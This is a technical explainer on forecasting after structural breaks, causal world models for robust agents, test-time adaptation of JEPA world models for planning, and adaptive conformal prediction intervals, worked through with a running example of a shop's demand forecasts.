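Good forecasts combined with wrong estimates of the effects of actions are more dangerous for a planner than the reverse, because the forecasts don't reveal the error.

### Good forecasts without causes

Hendry shows that nobody can prove in general that a model built on the causes of demand will forecast better than one that ignores them, unless the causal model matches the process exactly, including its latest changes. In an artificial economy he constructed, national output depends only on the exchange rate until a break, and only on the interest rate afterwards. A forecaster who doesn't know about the switch keeps using the exchange rate. Predicting no change from the last period can give a smaller bias than this, even though past output has no influence on present output.

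The equilibrium-correction model shows when this happens. Growth in that model is g + a × (gap − μ) plus noise. If g and μ change to g′ and μ′ but the forecaster keeps the old values, the bias one period ahead is

(g′ − g) − a × (μ′ − μ).

In the shop, g is 0, a is −0.5, and μ rises from 100 to 140, which gives the same 20 units as before. The double-differenced device, which repeats the latest change, has no bias once demand has settled, even though the latest change does not cause the next one in this model.

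The causal model is again the more accurate one as soon as it is updated with the new values of g and μ. With its mean set to 140, the shop's model has a mean squared error of 25, compared with 83 for the double-differenced device. The non-causal forecast is better only while the causal model is out of date. Hendry cites a 1997 study by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen of the Norwegian central bank's model that fits this pattern. Over a single 12-quarter forecast, the bank's model did well and an equivalent of the double-differenced device did worst. When the researchers divided the same period into three four-quarter forecasts, so that more forecasts started after a break, the device ranked first more often than any other method. The bank's model also had the advantage of being given the future values of its outside variables.

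Even a fairly small shift can make the non-causal forecast more accurate than the causal one. Hendry and Mizon note that many economic equations have typical errors of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the variable's level, so a location shift (a change in the variable's average level) of more than 2 per cent is enough to do this in the short term. By comparison, the British law that allowed interest on current accounts raised holdings of money by more than 40 per cent within a couple of years.

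The non-causal forecast is still not useful for choosing actions. The double-differenced device gives the same forecast for tomorrow with or without a price cut, so a planner that relied on it would conclude that price cuts have no effect on sales.

### A break that leaves few traces

Hendry's two-variable simulation shows how wrong the estimated effects can become. The data had a break halfway through, which tests usually missed. Each variable depended on the previous values of both, with the following coefficients.

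| Effect of a one-unit increase, one period later | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| First variable on itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second variable on the first | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| First variable on the second | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second variable on itself | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A planner might raise the second variable to lower the first. This works before the break, but afterwards the same action raises the first variable by 0.20 in the next period and leaves it 0.15 higher in the period after that. Hendry plotted the responses to such shocks and found that most had changed sign. A model fitted to the whole sample would estimate the effect of the second variable on the first as close to zero.

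When nothing changed, the tests' false alarm rates were close to the intended 5 and 1 per cent, so the tests weren't unusually strict. The forecast errors still averaged zero because both means stayed at zero. Squared errors contain a little more information. If the two variables have equal and independent noise, an agent that keeps the old coefficients will see its root mean squared forecast error rise by 9 per cent for the first variable and 27 per cent for the second. It could still take dozens of periods to distinguish these increases from chance.

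The same can happen in the shop. Suppose that in every 100 days the agent cuts the price once and raises it once by the same amount. A cut used to add 10 units to demand and a rise used to remove 10. Customers then start to take a low price as a sign of poor quality, and both effects reverse. The forecast is now 20 units too high on the day of a cut and 20 too low on the day of a rise. The agent also misjudges underlying demand on those days, which causes errors of 10 units on the following days. The errors from the cut and the rise cancel, so the average error remains zero, and the RMSFE rises only from 5 to 5.9. But a planner with 10 surplus units would cut the price to clear them and end the day with 20 unsold.

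Castle and colleagues give the general formula. If the agent changes its action by an amount d, the average forecast error is

change in the mean + (new effect − old effect) × d.

The second term disappears when d is zero, however much the effect has changed, and it averages out when price cuts and rises balance. An engineer can prevent this averaging by recording errors separately for each action. In the shop, the first price cut after the reversal would produce an error of about −20, which is four times the usual noise but would be hidden in the overall average.

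### Checking an effect before relying on it

A planner would rather discover such a change before acting on a bad estimate. Castle and colleagues propose a test of *invariance*, which means that the relation between action and outcome stays the same when the policy changes. It has two stages:

1. The researcher looks for past shifts in the policy variable itself. In the shop, the manager may have kept prices lower than usual for a whole summer.
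2. The researcher adds the dates of those shifts to the model of demand. If the model already accounts correctly for the effect of prices, the dates should explain nothing further.

In simulations of 100 periods, the average level of the policy variable shifted by two standard deviations after period 80. Its ordinary variation suggested an effect of 2 per unit, but the lasting shift had a smaller effect. A test for this discrepancy detected it 99 per cent of the time when the true effect of the shift was 1.5 per unit, and 60 per cent of the time when it was 1.75. The false alarm rate was close to the intended 1 per cent.

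This test finds only discrepancies that show up when the policy variable shifts. Another method looks for changes in the effect itself, by allowing the coefficient on the policy variable to change at any date and keeping only the clearly significant changes. In one artificial series of 200 periods, it detected a ten-period change that was barely visible in a graph. Both methods need past variation in the action, so a shop that has never changed its prices cannot use either one to study their effect.

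### What an agent must know to do well after many shifts

So far, an engineer has supplied the causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that copes with many kinds of shift must have learned a causal model, whatever its design. They define a causal model as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. With such a model, one can calculate what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside.

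They measure performance by regret, the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. They prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large class, its decisions alone contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The bound on the model's errors is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ for small δ.

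The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the shop's agent chooses between a small and a large order and earns 1 if the order matches demand and 0 otherwise. On warm days, demand is high with probability 0.8. The agent doesn't see the weather, but researchers tell it that one outside intervention will make the day warm with probability q, and that otherwise a different intervention will force demand to be low. Demand is then high with probability 0.8q, so the best order changes from small to large when 0.8q reaches 0.5, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 0.8 without any sales data. A similar experiment with cold days gives the probability of high demand on those days, and the two probabilities together give the causal effect of warmth on demand. If the agent may have regret of up to 0.05,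 it can switch at any q between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the observer's estimate will lie between about 0.76 and 0.84.

Several assumptions matter for how far the theorem applies:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred and must respond without collecting data under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt add that the theorem also covers an agent that does equally well without being told, since it could simply ignore the information.
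- It does well under all mixtures of *local interventions* on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing demand at 100 or adding 40 to it.
- Its decision doesn't affect the environment it is trying to predict. Stock orders meet this condition but price cuts don't, because they change demand.
- The best decision depends on the environment, and the environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. A variable that changes only the spread of demand, for example, can't be recovered from an agent that cares only about average demand.

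The third assumption excludes most planning problems in this example. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without it, because it mainly serves to simplify the proofs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals in environments where actions change the next state. But the paper also shows that an optimal agent that looks only at immediate results need not learn the probabilities of the next state. For instance, an agent choosing the better of two prices for today may only need to know which one sells more, not how much more. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues work on such theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

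Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store the model as a separate part that engineers could find and inspect. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the shop's records can't separate the effect of price cuts from that of holidays, more records of the same kind won't help. Nobody can test an agent under every possible shift, so a good score on a few is only partial evidence of causal knowledge.

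Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy under any known intervention, and small errors in the model cause only small regret. The same model can also be used for other objectives in that environment, so the shop could switch from maximising profit to reducing waste without relearning how demand works.

### Why the theorem and Hendry's result agree

Hendry's finding that differencing copes with location shifts without causal knowledge doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two results concern agents with different information. On the evening before the shop's mean moves to 140, an agent that has a causal model and learns of the change forecasts 120. The differenced model can't use the announcement, so it still forecasts 100. It catches up only after it receives a day of new demand data, which the agent in the theorem doesn't get.

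Because Hendry's breaks are unannounced, no agent can have low regret on the first day of one. The theorem's condition therefore fails, and the theorem implies nothing about what the agent knows. From the second day, differencing does well because today's demand already reflects the new mean. But differencing would do badly under many other shifts in the theorem's large class, such as an announced event that doubles demand for one day.

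The causal model does worse in Hendry's comparison because one of its numbers is out of date. Its estimate of the effect of a price cut may still be right, which suggests using the two kinds of model for different parts of the same forecast.

### Adding the effect of an action to a robust forecast

Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, start from a puzzle. A finance minister receives the best available forecast, from a method that ignores policy, and responds with a large tax cut. The method's forecast doesn't change, although everyone can see that it should. They solve this by separating unknown breaks, which differencing handles well, from a known action, whose effect a causal model can estimate:

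combined forecast = robust forecast + (causal forecast with the action − causal forecast without it).

The combined forecast starts with the robust forecast, which comes from a break-resistant predictor, and adds the causal model's estimate of the action's effect. That estimate is the difference between the causal model's forecasts with and without the action, so any error in the model's mean appears in both and cancels. In the shop, ignoring noise, demand has settled at 140, which is the robust forecast for tomorrow, and the agent is considering a price cut. Its old causal model forecasts 120 without the cut and 130 with it, so the combined forecast with the cut is 140 + (130 − 120) = 150.

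| Method | Forecast with a price cut | Error (demand minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Old causal model | 130 | 20 |
| Robust forecast | 140 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 135 | 15 |
| Combined forecast | 150 | 0 |

Averaging, the usual way to pool forecasts, keeps half of each method's mistake.

Hendry and Mizon tested the idea on British consumer spending from mid-1974 to mid-1976, after the first oil crisis. They assumed that a model with inflation in it was correct, and used it to calculate what spending would have been if a tax cut had raised incomes by 2.5 per cent. They then forecast spending in this scenario with a causal model that wrongly left out inflation, with a double-differenced model, and with a combination of the two. The table gives root mean square forecast errors (RMSFEs) in per cent, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Hendry and Mizon report.

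| Method | First four quarters | All eight quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model without inflation | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Double-differenced model | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Combined forecast | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The combination was clearly best over the first year. Over two years it did slightly worse than the double-differenced model alone, because the tax cut happened to offset part of that model's errors. The test favoured the combination, because the faulty causal model's estimate of the tax cut's effect was close to the assumed truth. Hendry and Mizon call their result an existence theorem and acknowledge that they have no criteria for when the method will do better.

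### When the combination makes things worse

Adding an estimated effect to a robust forecast improves the average forecast only if the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If a price cut now adds only 4 units, the robust forecast alone is 4 too low, but adding the old estimate of 10 makes it 6 too high. If a cut now reduces sales by 10 units, the combined forecast is 20 too high, and the plan is wrong too. An intercept correction can bring later forecasts closer to actual demand, but the planner will still expect the next cut to add 10 units.

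Hendry and Mizon list three faults that make a causal model unfit for planning, all of which can be invisible in past data. The model may identify the wrong cause, as when holidays rather than price cuts brought in the extra customers. The link between action and outcome may depend on something else that can change, such as whether a shopping app displays discounted goods first. The new policy may itself change the effect, as when customers learn to wait for Friday's discount.

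Even a correct estimate of an action's effect can lead to a wrong forecast if the baseline already includes that effect. Suppose the price is low today, demand is 150, and the agent plans to keep the price low tomorrow. A random walk forecast for tomorrow is 150. Adding the low price's effect of 10 would count it twice and give 160. The agent should add only the effect of changing the price from today's level, which is zero here. A differenced version of the shop's model avoids this problem.

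The combined forecast also keeps its baseline's extra noise and, like the baseline, gives no protection against a break that comes after the agent has made its plan.

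## Updating a learned world model while planning

When a causal model's estimate of an action's effect is out of date, the agent has to correct the model, because a robust baseline doesn't help. Test-time adaptation does this by updating part of a trained model with data received during use. Four methods from 2026 apply it to world models used to plan from camera images.

### One cycle

The models follow a design called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, which pairs an image encoder with a predictor of the next code. Each cycle is a round of model predictive control with a model update added:

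1. The encoder turns the current image into a code, and does the same with an image of the goal.
2. The planner uses the predictor to work out where candidate sequences of actions would lead, and picks the one whose predicted codes come closest to the goal's code.
3. The agent carries out the first action, or a short block of actions.
4. The camera records the result, and the encoder turns the new image into a code.
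5. The program compares this code with the predicted one. The average squared difference is the prediction loss.
6. The program moves selected parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss (a gradient step).
7. The planner plans again from the new image, using the updated model.

Suppose an object in a maze has become lighter, so a push moves it three cells instead of two. The predictor's output was the code for two cells, but the new image gives the code for three, which becomes the training target. Nobody needs to label it or supply a reward, because the loss depends only on the prediction's accuracy, not on whether the outcome was desirable. The shop's agent learns from each day's sales in the same way.

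Because the encoder also produces the target, updating it could lead it to give every image the same code. The prediction loss would then be zero, but the model would be useless. AdaJEPA, the first of the four methods, therefore holds the target fixed during each update.

### What the four methods change

Wang and colleagues developed AdaJEPA, and Mete and colleagues changed its loss to create optimistic test-time adaptation (OpTTA). *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets updates build up over hundreds of episodes. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a correction to it.

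| | AdaJEPA | OpTTA | JEPA-TTT | Residual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters that change | Last layers of encoder and predictor | Last layers of predictor, optionally of encoder | The predictor | Small added networks |
| Loss | Prediction loss | Prediction loss plus predicted cost of candidate plans | Prediction loss | Prediction loss (absolute differences) |
| Do updates last? | No, reset after each episode | No, reset after each task | Yes, over 500 episodes | Yes, fixed after three episodes |
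| Data for each update | Last five transitions | Last five transitions | Sample of all transitions so far | Up to three episodes |
| Shifts tested | Shapes, images, physics, maze layouts | Shapes, images, physics | Eight changes in the effects of actions | Centre of mass, friction |

AdaJEPA takes one gradient step after each block of five actions, which adds at most 0.03 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulated mazes and on a task in which a round pusher moves a block to a target position. Success nearly doubled with block shapes that were not in its training data. The maze figures below are for a planner that samples action sequences, and each condition had 150 episodes.

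| Change in the maze | Frozen model | AdaJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the usual mass | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Twenty times the usual damping | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Unfamiliar layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfamiliar layouts, updating the predictor's first layers instead of its last | 49.3% | 70.7% |

The gains under changed physics are hardly larger than the variation between runs. The frozen model already performed well, perhaps because it predicts from three frames and can infer the new dynamics from them.

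AdaJEPA also helps when conditions have not changed. A model trained on 1,000 pushing sequences with a single shape succeeded 28 per cent of the time on that shape without adaptation and 61 per cent with it. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many sequences reached only 44 per cent. Some of the benefit of updating therefore comes from making up for incomplete training.

JEPA-TTT has more time to learn. Zhang and colleagues changed the effects of actions in four simulated environments, for example by rotating every commanded movement by 90 degrees or by swapping a robot arm's axes and delaying its response. Instead of a goal image, their planner uses a network that estimates the task score from a code. They train this network before deployment, then freeze it along with the encoder. Averaged over eight shifts, the frozen model's task score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and JEPA-TTT's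 best was 0.68. Task scores measure results such as how much of the target the block covers, and are not success rates. The 0.68 is the highest of ten evaluations, so it overstates the method's typical performance. The average over the whole run was 0.57.

A version of AdaJEPA scored 0.30 on the same shifts. It had little chance to improve, because it resets to the original model after each episode, and an episode in three of the four environments allows only ten updates. In a controlled comparison, resetting greatly lowered the score of JEPA-TTT. Two versions made the same number of updates, but the one that reset after each episode scored 0.29, while the one that kept its updates scored 0.73.

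On the pushing task, the original model scored only 0.27 before any shift, and 500 more episodes without a shift raised this to 0.36. The scores of 0.49 and 0.62 after the two pushing shifts therefore probably include some improvement that would have happened without a shift.

Suliga and colleagues had far less data. Their robot had to push a box forward without letting it turn. In one test they hid a weight on one side of the box, and in the other they laid a cloth under half of its track. The robot attempted the task three times, which gave 24 camera frames. After each attempt, the program trained small networks inside the predictor and another that corrected its output. These networks added nothing at first, so the corrected model started out identical to the original. They stayed fixed after the third attempt.

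| Condition | Frozen model | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot, hidden weight | 0% | 90% |
| Physical robot, cloth | 3.3% | 100% |
| Simulation, hidden weight | 0% | 56.7% |

Before the changes, the frozen model succeeded in 86.7 per cent of runs on the physical robot. Each robot figure comes from 30 runs.

### Does lower prediction error give better plans?

Three of the four methods minimise prediction loss alone. The shop shows why Mete and colleagues think this is not enough.

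In this simplified example, demand has no persistence. Mean demand has moved from 100 to 140, and a price cut still adds 10 units. The agent's model has two parameters, a baseline of 100 and a price-cut effect of 10. The agent cuts the price, forecasts 110 and sells 150. It can't tell from this error of 40 which parameter is wrong, so a gradient step on half the squared error changes both equally. With a learning rate of 0.5, each rises by 20.

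| | With a price cut | Without | Effect of the cut | Mean squared error over both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 150 | 140 | 10 | |
| Model before the update | 110 | 100 | 10 | 1,600 |
| Model after the update | 150 | 120 | 30 | 200 |

The update removed seven eighths of the squared error, but it also tripled the agent's estimate of the effect of a price cut, and that estimate had been correct. If the agent now cuts the price every day, its forecasts will be right and it will never find the mistake. Control theorists have known this as a problem of closed-loop identifiability since the 1970s.

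OpTTA's answer is to add a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + α × average predicted cost of the candidate plans.

A planner normally lowers the predicted cost by changing the plan. The second term lowers it by changing the model, which makes the model more optimistic about reaching the goal. The agent then tries the plan and either reaches the goal or collects data that correct the model. If the shop's agent wanted to sell 140 units at full price, the second term would raise its forecast of 120 until the agent tried keeping the full price. It would then sell 140 units and could correct the baseline. The idea goes back to a method that P. R. Kumar, one of OpTTA's three authors, published with A. Becker in 1982. The weight α starts at zero for each task and rises until both terms influence the parameters about equally.

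Mete and colleagues compared the two losses with the same starting model, planner, data buffer, parameters and number of updates. The table gives success rates in per cent when only the predictor changes. LeWM, DINO-WM and temporal straightening are latent world models. "Altered images" covers seven changes, including blur, noise and darkening.

| Setting | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
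| Pushing, altered images, LeWM | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Pushing, altered images, temporal straightening | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Pushing, altered images, DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Two-jointed arm, altered images, LeWM | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Two rooms, altered images, LeWM | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Pushing, new colours, temporal straightening | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing, new shapes, temporal straightening | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
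| Maze, new mass or damping, temporal straightening | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Average | 53.0 | 59.9 | 66.5 |

OpTTA roughly doubled the average gain, from 6.9 to 13.5 points. When the researchers reversed the sign of the second term, which made the model pessimistic, the results were worse than AdaJEPA's on both tasks where they tried it. OpTTA did not consistently fit the agent's own transitions better than AdaJEPA, but on the two-jointed arm it was more accurate, as the theory predicts, on a route to the goal that the agent had never taken.

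This is good but limited evidence that the loss matters. Only the maze setting changes the physics, and the two methods differ there by less than two points. OpTTA also raised success on the ordinary pushing task from 68.4 to 91.6 per cent with temporal straightening, so much of its benefit isn't specific to shifts. Which layer is updated can matter almost as much as the loss. In one test with darkened images, AdaJEPA's success rose from 44.7 to 68.7 per cent when it updated the predictor's first block instead of the last, which closed most of the gap to OpTTA.

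The few-shot experiments show more directly that improving prediction accuracy is not enough. Suliga and colleagues trained one correction on the box with the hidden weight and another on an ordinary box. The ordinary-box correction achieved 95 per cent of the other's error reduction for the side camera and 72 per cent for the wrist camera. Yet with the hidden weight, it succeeded in 6 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 72 per cent for the correction trained on the weighted box. Most of the error came from a general mismatch that had little to do with the weight.

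*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides prediction error into two parts. *Centre* error is the error in the predicted average outcome of all candidate actions, and *response* error is the error in how the predicted outcomes differ from that average. In the shop, the update reduced the squared centre error from 1,600 to 100 but raised the squared response error from 0 to 100.

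The researchers measured both parts of the error for four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting points. Centre error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then replaced one part at a time with its true value, which a working agent wouldn't know. In six of the 14, correcting only the responses led to better choices than correcting only the centre, although it left more total error. In a separate study of a fifth model, correcting the centre worked better on two tasks, as it would for the shop's stock orders. Training models to predict responses more accurately improved some of these measures but didn't clearly improve success in planning.

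An average can also hide a few important errors. In one experiment from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in the variable that showed which goal was active sent the agent into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the total error did not predict which episodes would fail.

Sometimes planning fails because of the objective rather than the predictor. According to *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), the squared difference between codes is a poor measure of distance when the goal is far away, and can even shrink as the agent moves away from the goal. Among four trained models, those with the more accurate predictors did worse over long distances. This weakness in the distance measure might explain why both AdaJEPA and OpTTA failed in the two-room task, where the agent must pass through a door. JEPA-TTT, whose score counts the route through the door, improved from 0.21 to 0.80 on one of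 its two-room shifts. But it also had far more data and faced a different kind of shift, so its score may not explain the better result.

Across JEPA-TTT's eight shifts, prediction error fell by 83 per cent on average and every score rose. But the size of the drop in error often didn't match the size of the gain in score. In one pushing shift, adaptation removed only 45 per cent of the error but brought the score close to that of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics. In the two shifts with the jointed arm, adaptation removed 77 and 82 per cent of the error, but the scores reached only 0.76 and 0.69, compared with 0.999 for a model trained from scratch.

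Reducing prediction error helps planning if it corrects the predicted differences between the actions the planner is comparing, and if the planner measures progress sensibly. An engineer can't tell from the total error alone whether either condition holds.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

The plan with the lowest predicted cost may be good, or the model may have underestimated its cost. A longer search finds more plans of the second kind. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect of searching longer with a common planner, the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them and repeats. In a task with a wall between two rooms, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations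 of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

Keeping actions within the range of the training data raised success in the wall task to 52 per cent but lowered it in two other tasks. Tian and colleagues had more success with a *round-trip check*. A small network estimates from two successive predicted codes which actions, added together, would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match this estimate. Success in the wall task rose to 76 per cent, and planning took at most 3 per cent longer. These plans ran without replanning, which would normally correct some mistakes. With replanning, the check raised success in a robot-arm task with a cube from 70 to 81 per cent.

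Other remedies limit the search or improve the model where the planner searches. *Back on Track* (2026) draws candidate actions from around those of an existing policy, which reduces the problem without eliminating it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) carries out the planner's own action sequences and trains the model on the results. Even a search that stays close to familiar actions can fail. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searched near recorded actions for alternatives that the model predicted would reach the recorded outcome more exactly, but these alternatives missed it in the simulator.

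Tian and colleagues tested frozen models, so it isn't known how well the round-trip check works on a model that changes during use. This matters most for OpTTA, because its second term makes candidate plans look better. When Mete and colleagues applied that term only to the best candidate instead of all 200, success on the two-jointed arm was 65.3 per cent, below AdaJEPA's 70.7.

### Forgetting and odd transitions

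Updates that fit the new conditions can worsen performance under the old ones. In simulation, the correction for the hidden weight lowered success with an ordinary box from 85.3 to 54 per cent. AdaJEPA and OpTTA avoid this by resetting, which also discards everything useful they have learned. JEPA-TTT keeps its updates, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure what it forgets. It also samples all past transitions in its buffer equally, which could cause problems after a second shift because most of them would then be out of date.

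Residual adaptation is a possible compromise. It leaves the original model intact, so an engineer can switch the correction off when the old conditions return. An agent working alone would have to recognise that the old conditions had returned. Suliga and colleagues leave storing and reusing several corrections to future work.

A single unusual transition, such as a slip of the gripper, can push an update in the wrong direction, as the coach party did to the shop's intercept correction. Averaging over five transitions reduces this effect but slows adaptation. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of buffer, as well as no buffer, and success varied only from 81 to 87 per cent on a familiar block shape and from 35 to 44 per cent on a new one. The buffer of recent transitions gave the most stable gains. Another buffer kept the transitions with the largest errors, so it would retain an unusual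 transition the longest. None of these tests deliberately inserted a misleading transition, so they support averaging only indirectly.

### From simulation to physical robots

Of the four methods, only residual adaptation has results from a physical robot. Those results show that a few real attempts can be enough to repair a world model, but they cover one robot, one pushing task and two changes. Other ways of updating the model were less reliable with the same data. Retraining the whole predictor, for example, gave 100 per cent success with the cloth but only 20 per cent with the hidden weight.

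A correction learned in simulation gave no successes on the physical robot, and one learned on the robot had a success rate of at most 10 per cent in simulation. A developer would therefore have to collect the adaptation data on the robot itself. Changes to the table, the background or the colour of the box reduced performance less.

Speed is another obstacle. Each control step took about 28 seconds on the researchers' graphics card. That delay matters little for a box resting on a table, but a vehicle or a falling object would keep moving during it. OpTTA also learns partly by trying plans that its model predicts will work better than the evidence supports. A failed attempt does no damage in a simulated maze, but on a physical robot it could break the box or the arm.

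## Prediction intervals and cautious plans

A cautious agent allows for errors in its model before it acts, so it needs to know how large those errors might be. It often uses a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated frequency. In the shop, the daily noise has a standard deviation of 5 units. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the forecast plus or minus 8.2 units contains 90 per cent of outcomes. After mean demand moves from 100 to 140, the forecasts are 20 units too low, and an interval of the same width contains only about 1 per cent of outcomes.

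### Intervals from past errors

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals from a model's past errors without assuming normal noise or a good model. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a common version:

1. The developer fits the model to one part of the data and sets the rest aside for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, the developer computes a score that measures how badly the model did, such as the absolute error.
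3. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score would not exceed a chosen quantile of the calibration scores.

Suppose the shop has 99 calibration days and accepts a miss rate of 10 per cent. The 90th smallest absolute error is then the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means the data have the same joint distribution in any order. If tomorrow's error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100, which puts the outcome inside the interval.

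A location shift breaks this argument, because tomorrow's error would usually be the largest of the 100. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrated 80 per cent prediction sets for a classifier of handwritten digits, then altered the appearance of the images and added noise. At the strongest setting, coverage (the share of outcomes that the sets contain) fell to 24 per cent. Calibrating on labelled examples of the altered images restored coverage to 80 per cent, but the average set then contained 5.5 of the ten digits. Their own method, which needs no labels for the altered images, reached 53 per cent with an average of 2.3 digits. Recalibration made the sets large enough to allow for the classifier's worse performance, but did not improve the classifier.

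### Widening the interval or moving it

The shop faces the same choice between larger sets and better forecasts. The table shows four intervals for tomorrow's demand once demand has settled around 140.

| Interval | Units either side | Average range | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast, old width | 8.2 | 112 to 128 | 1% |
| Old forecast, wider | 26.4 | 94 to 146 | 90% |
| Intercept-corrected forecast | 11.6 | 128 to 152 | 90% |
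| Forecast that uses the new mean | 8.2 | 132 to 148 | 90% |

Widening the interval around the old forecast restores coverage but makes the interval more than twice as wide as the corrected one. The lower half is almost useless, because demand falls below the old forecast only about once in 30,000 days. A planner using this interval to avoid surplus stock would prepare for sales of 94 units, although demand rarely falls below 128.

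The agent should therefore correct the centre of the interval before adjusting its width. On the first day of the shift, correction can't help yet, and the interval, which extends 11.6 units either side of its centre, contains demand only about 12 per cent of the time.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for data whose distribution changes. The agent still takes its intervals from past errors, but it changes which quantile it uses:

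new level = old level + step size × (target miss rate − miss).

The terms have the following meanings:

- The *level* is the miss rate for which the agent currently sets its interval. At a level of 0.1, it uses the 90th percentile of past errors.
- The *target miss rate* is the share of misses the user accepts in the long run.
- *Miss* is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside.
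- The *step size* determines how much each outcome changes the level.

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. If the level falls below 0, the interval contains every number, so the next outcome can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome must miss. These two rules keep the level within one step of the range from 0 to 1. From this, Gibbs and Candès derive a bound that holds for any data at all:

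|share of misses − target| ≤ (larger of first level and 1 − first level, plus step size) / (step size × number of steps).

If the first level is also 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.91/10 = 0.091, which allows a miss rate anywhere from 0.9 to 19.1 per cent. After 100 steps the bound is 0.91, which allows any miss rate.

The same proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, so misses can exceed the target number by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11. At most 111 of the first 1,000 outcomes can therefore miss. But the 11 extra misses can all occur close together, when the agent most needs a reliable interval.

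Suppose the agent in the shop keeps its old forecasting rule, has 400 stored errors from before the shift and adds each new one. Almost none of the old errors is near 20 units, so about ten outcomes in a row would fall outside the interval before it widened enough to contain them. With ACI and a step size of 0.05, three misses push the level below zero, and the fourth interval contains every possible number. ACI around the intercept-corrected forecast would usually miss only on the first day, apart from the ordinary one miss in ten.

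Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 shares, with a step size of 0.005. Averaged over two-year windows, coverage stayed near 90 per cent, varying about as much as it would by chance alone. This held for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed level failed to maintain that coverage. However, ten misses in a row lower a two-year average by only about two percentage points, so these averages could hide a short run of misses.

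### Recalculating old errors

ACI normally uses the errors in the agent's original forecasts. Once the model has learned the new conditions, its old errors are a poor guide to its present accuracy. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, therefore recalculate all the errors in a recent window whenever a new observation arrives. Each recalculated error is the error the model would make on one observation if it had learned from all the others in the window.

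Refitting the model once for each observation would be slow. Jun and Ohn avoid this by using *linear smoothers*, models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes. For many of these models,

recalculated error = ordinary error / (1 − the outcome's weight in its own prediction).

For example, if the prediction is the mean of ten days, each day has a weight of 0.1 in its own prediction. If one day is 9 units above the mean of all ten, it is 9/(1 − 0.1) = 10 units above the mean of the other nine.

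In simulations with 1,000 observations, the relation between inputs and outcome changed abruptly after the first 250. The table compares ordinary and recalculated errors for the same kind of model, using ACI with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The results are averaged over 50 runs.

| Simulation | Errors | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | Ordinary | 95.5% | 4.13 |
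| Linear relation | Recalculated | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Curved relation | Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Curved relation | Recalculated | 90.3% | 2.13 |

Recalculation made the intervals 30 and 19 per cent narrower and brought coverage closer to the target. The ordinary intervals were probably too wide because large errors from just after the shift stayed in the record after the model had improved.

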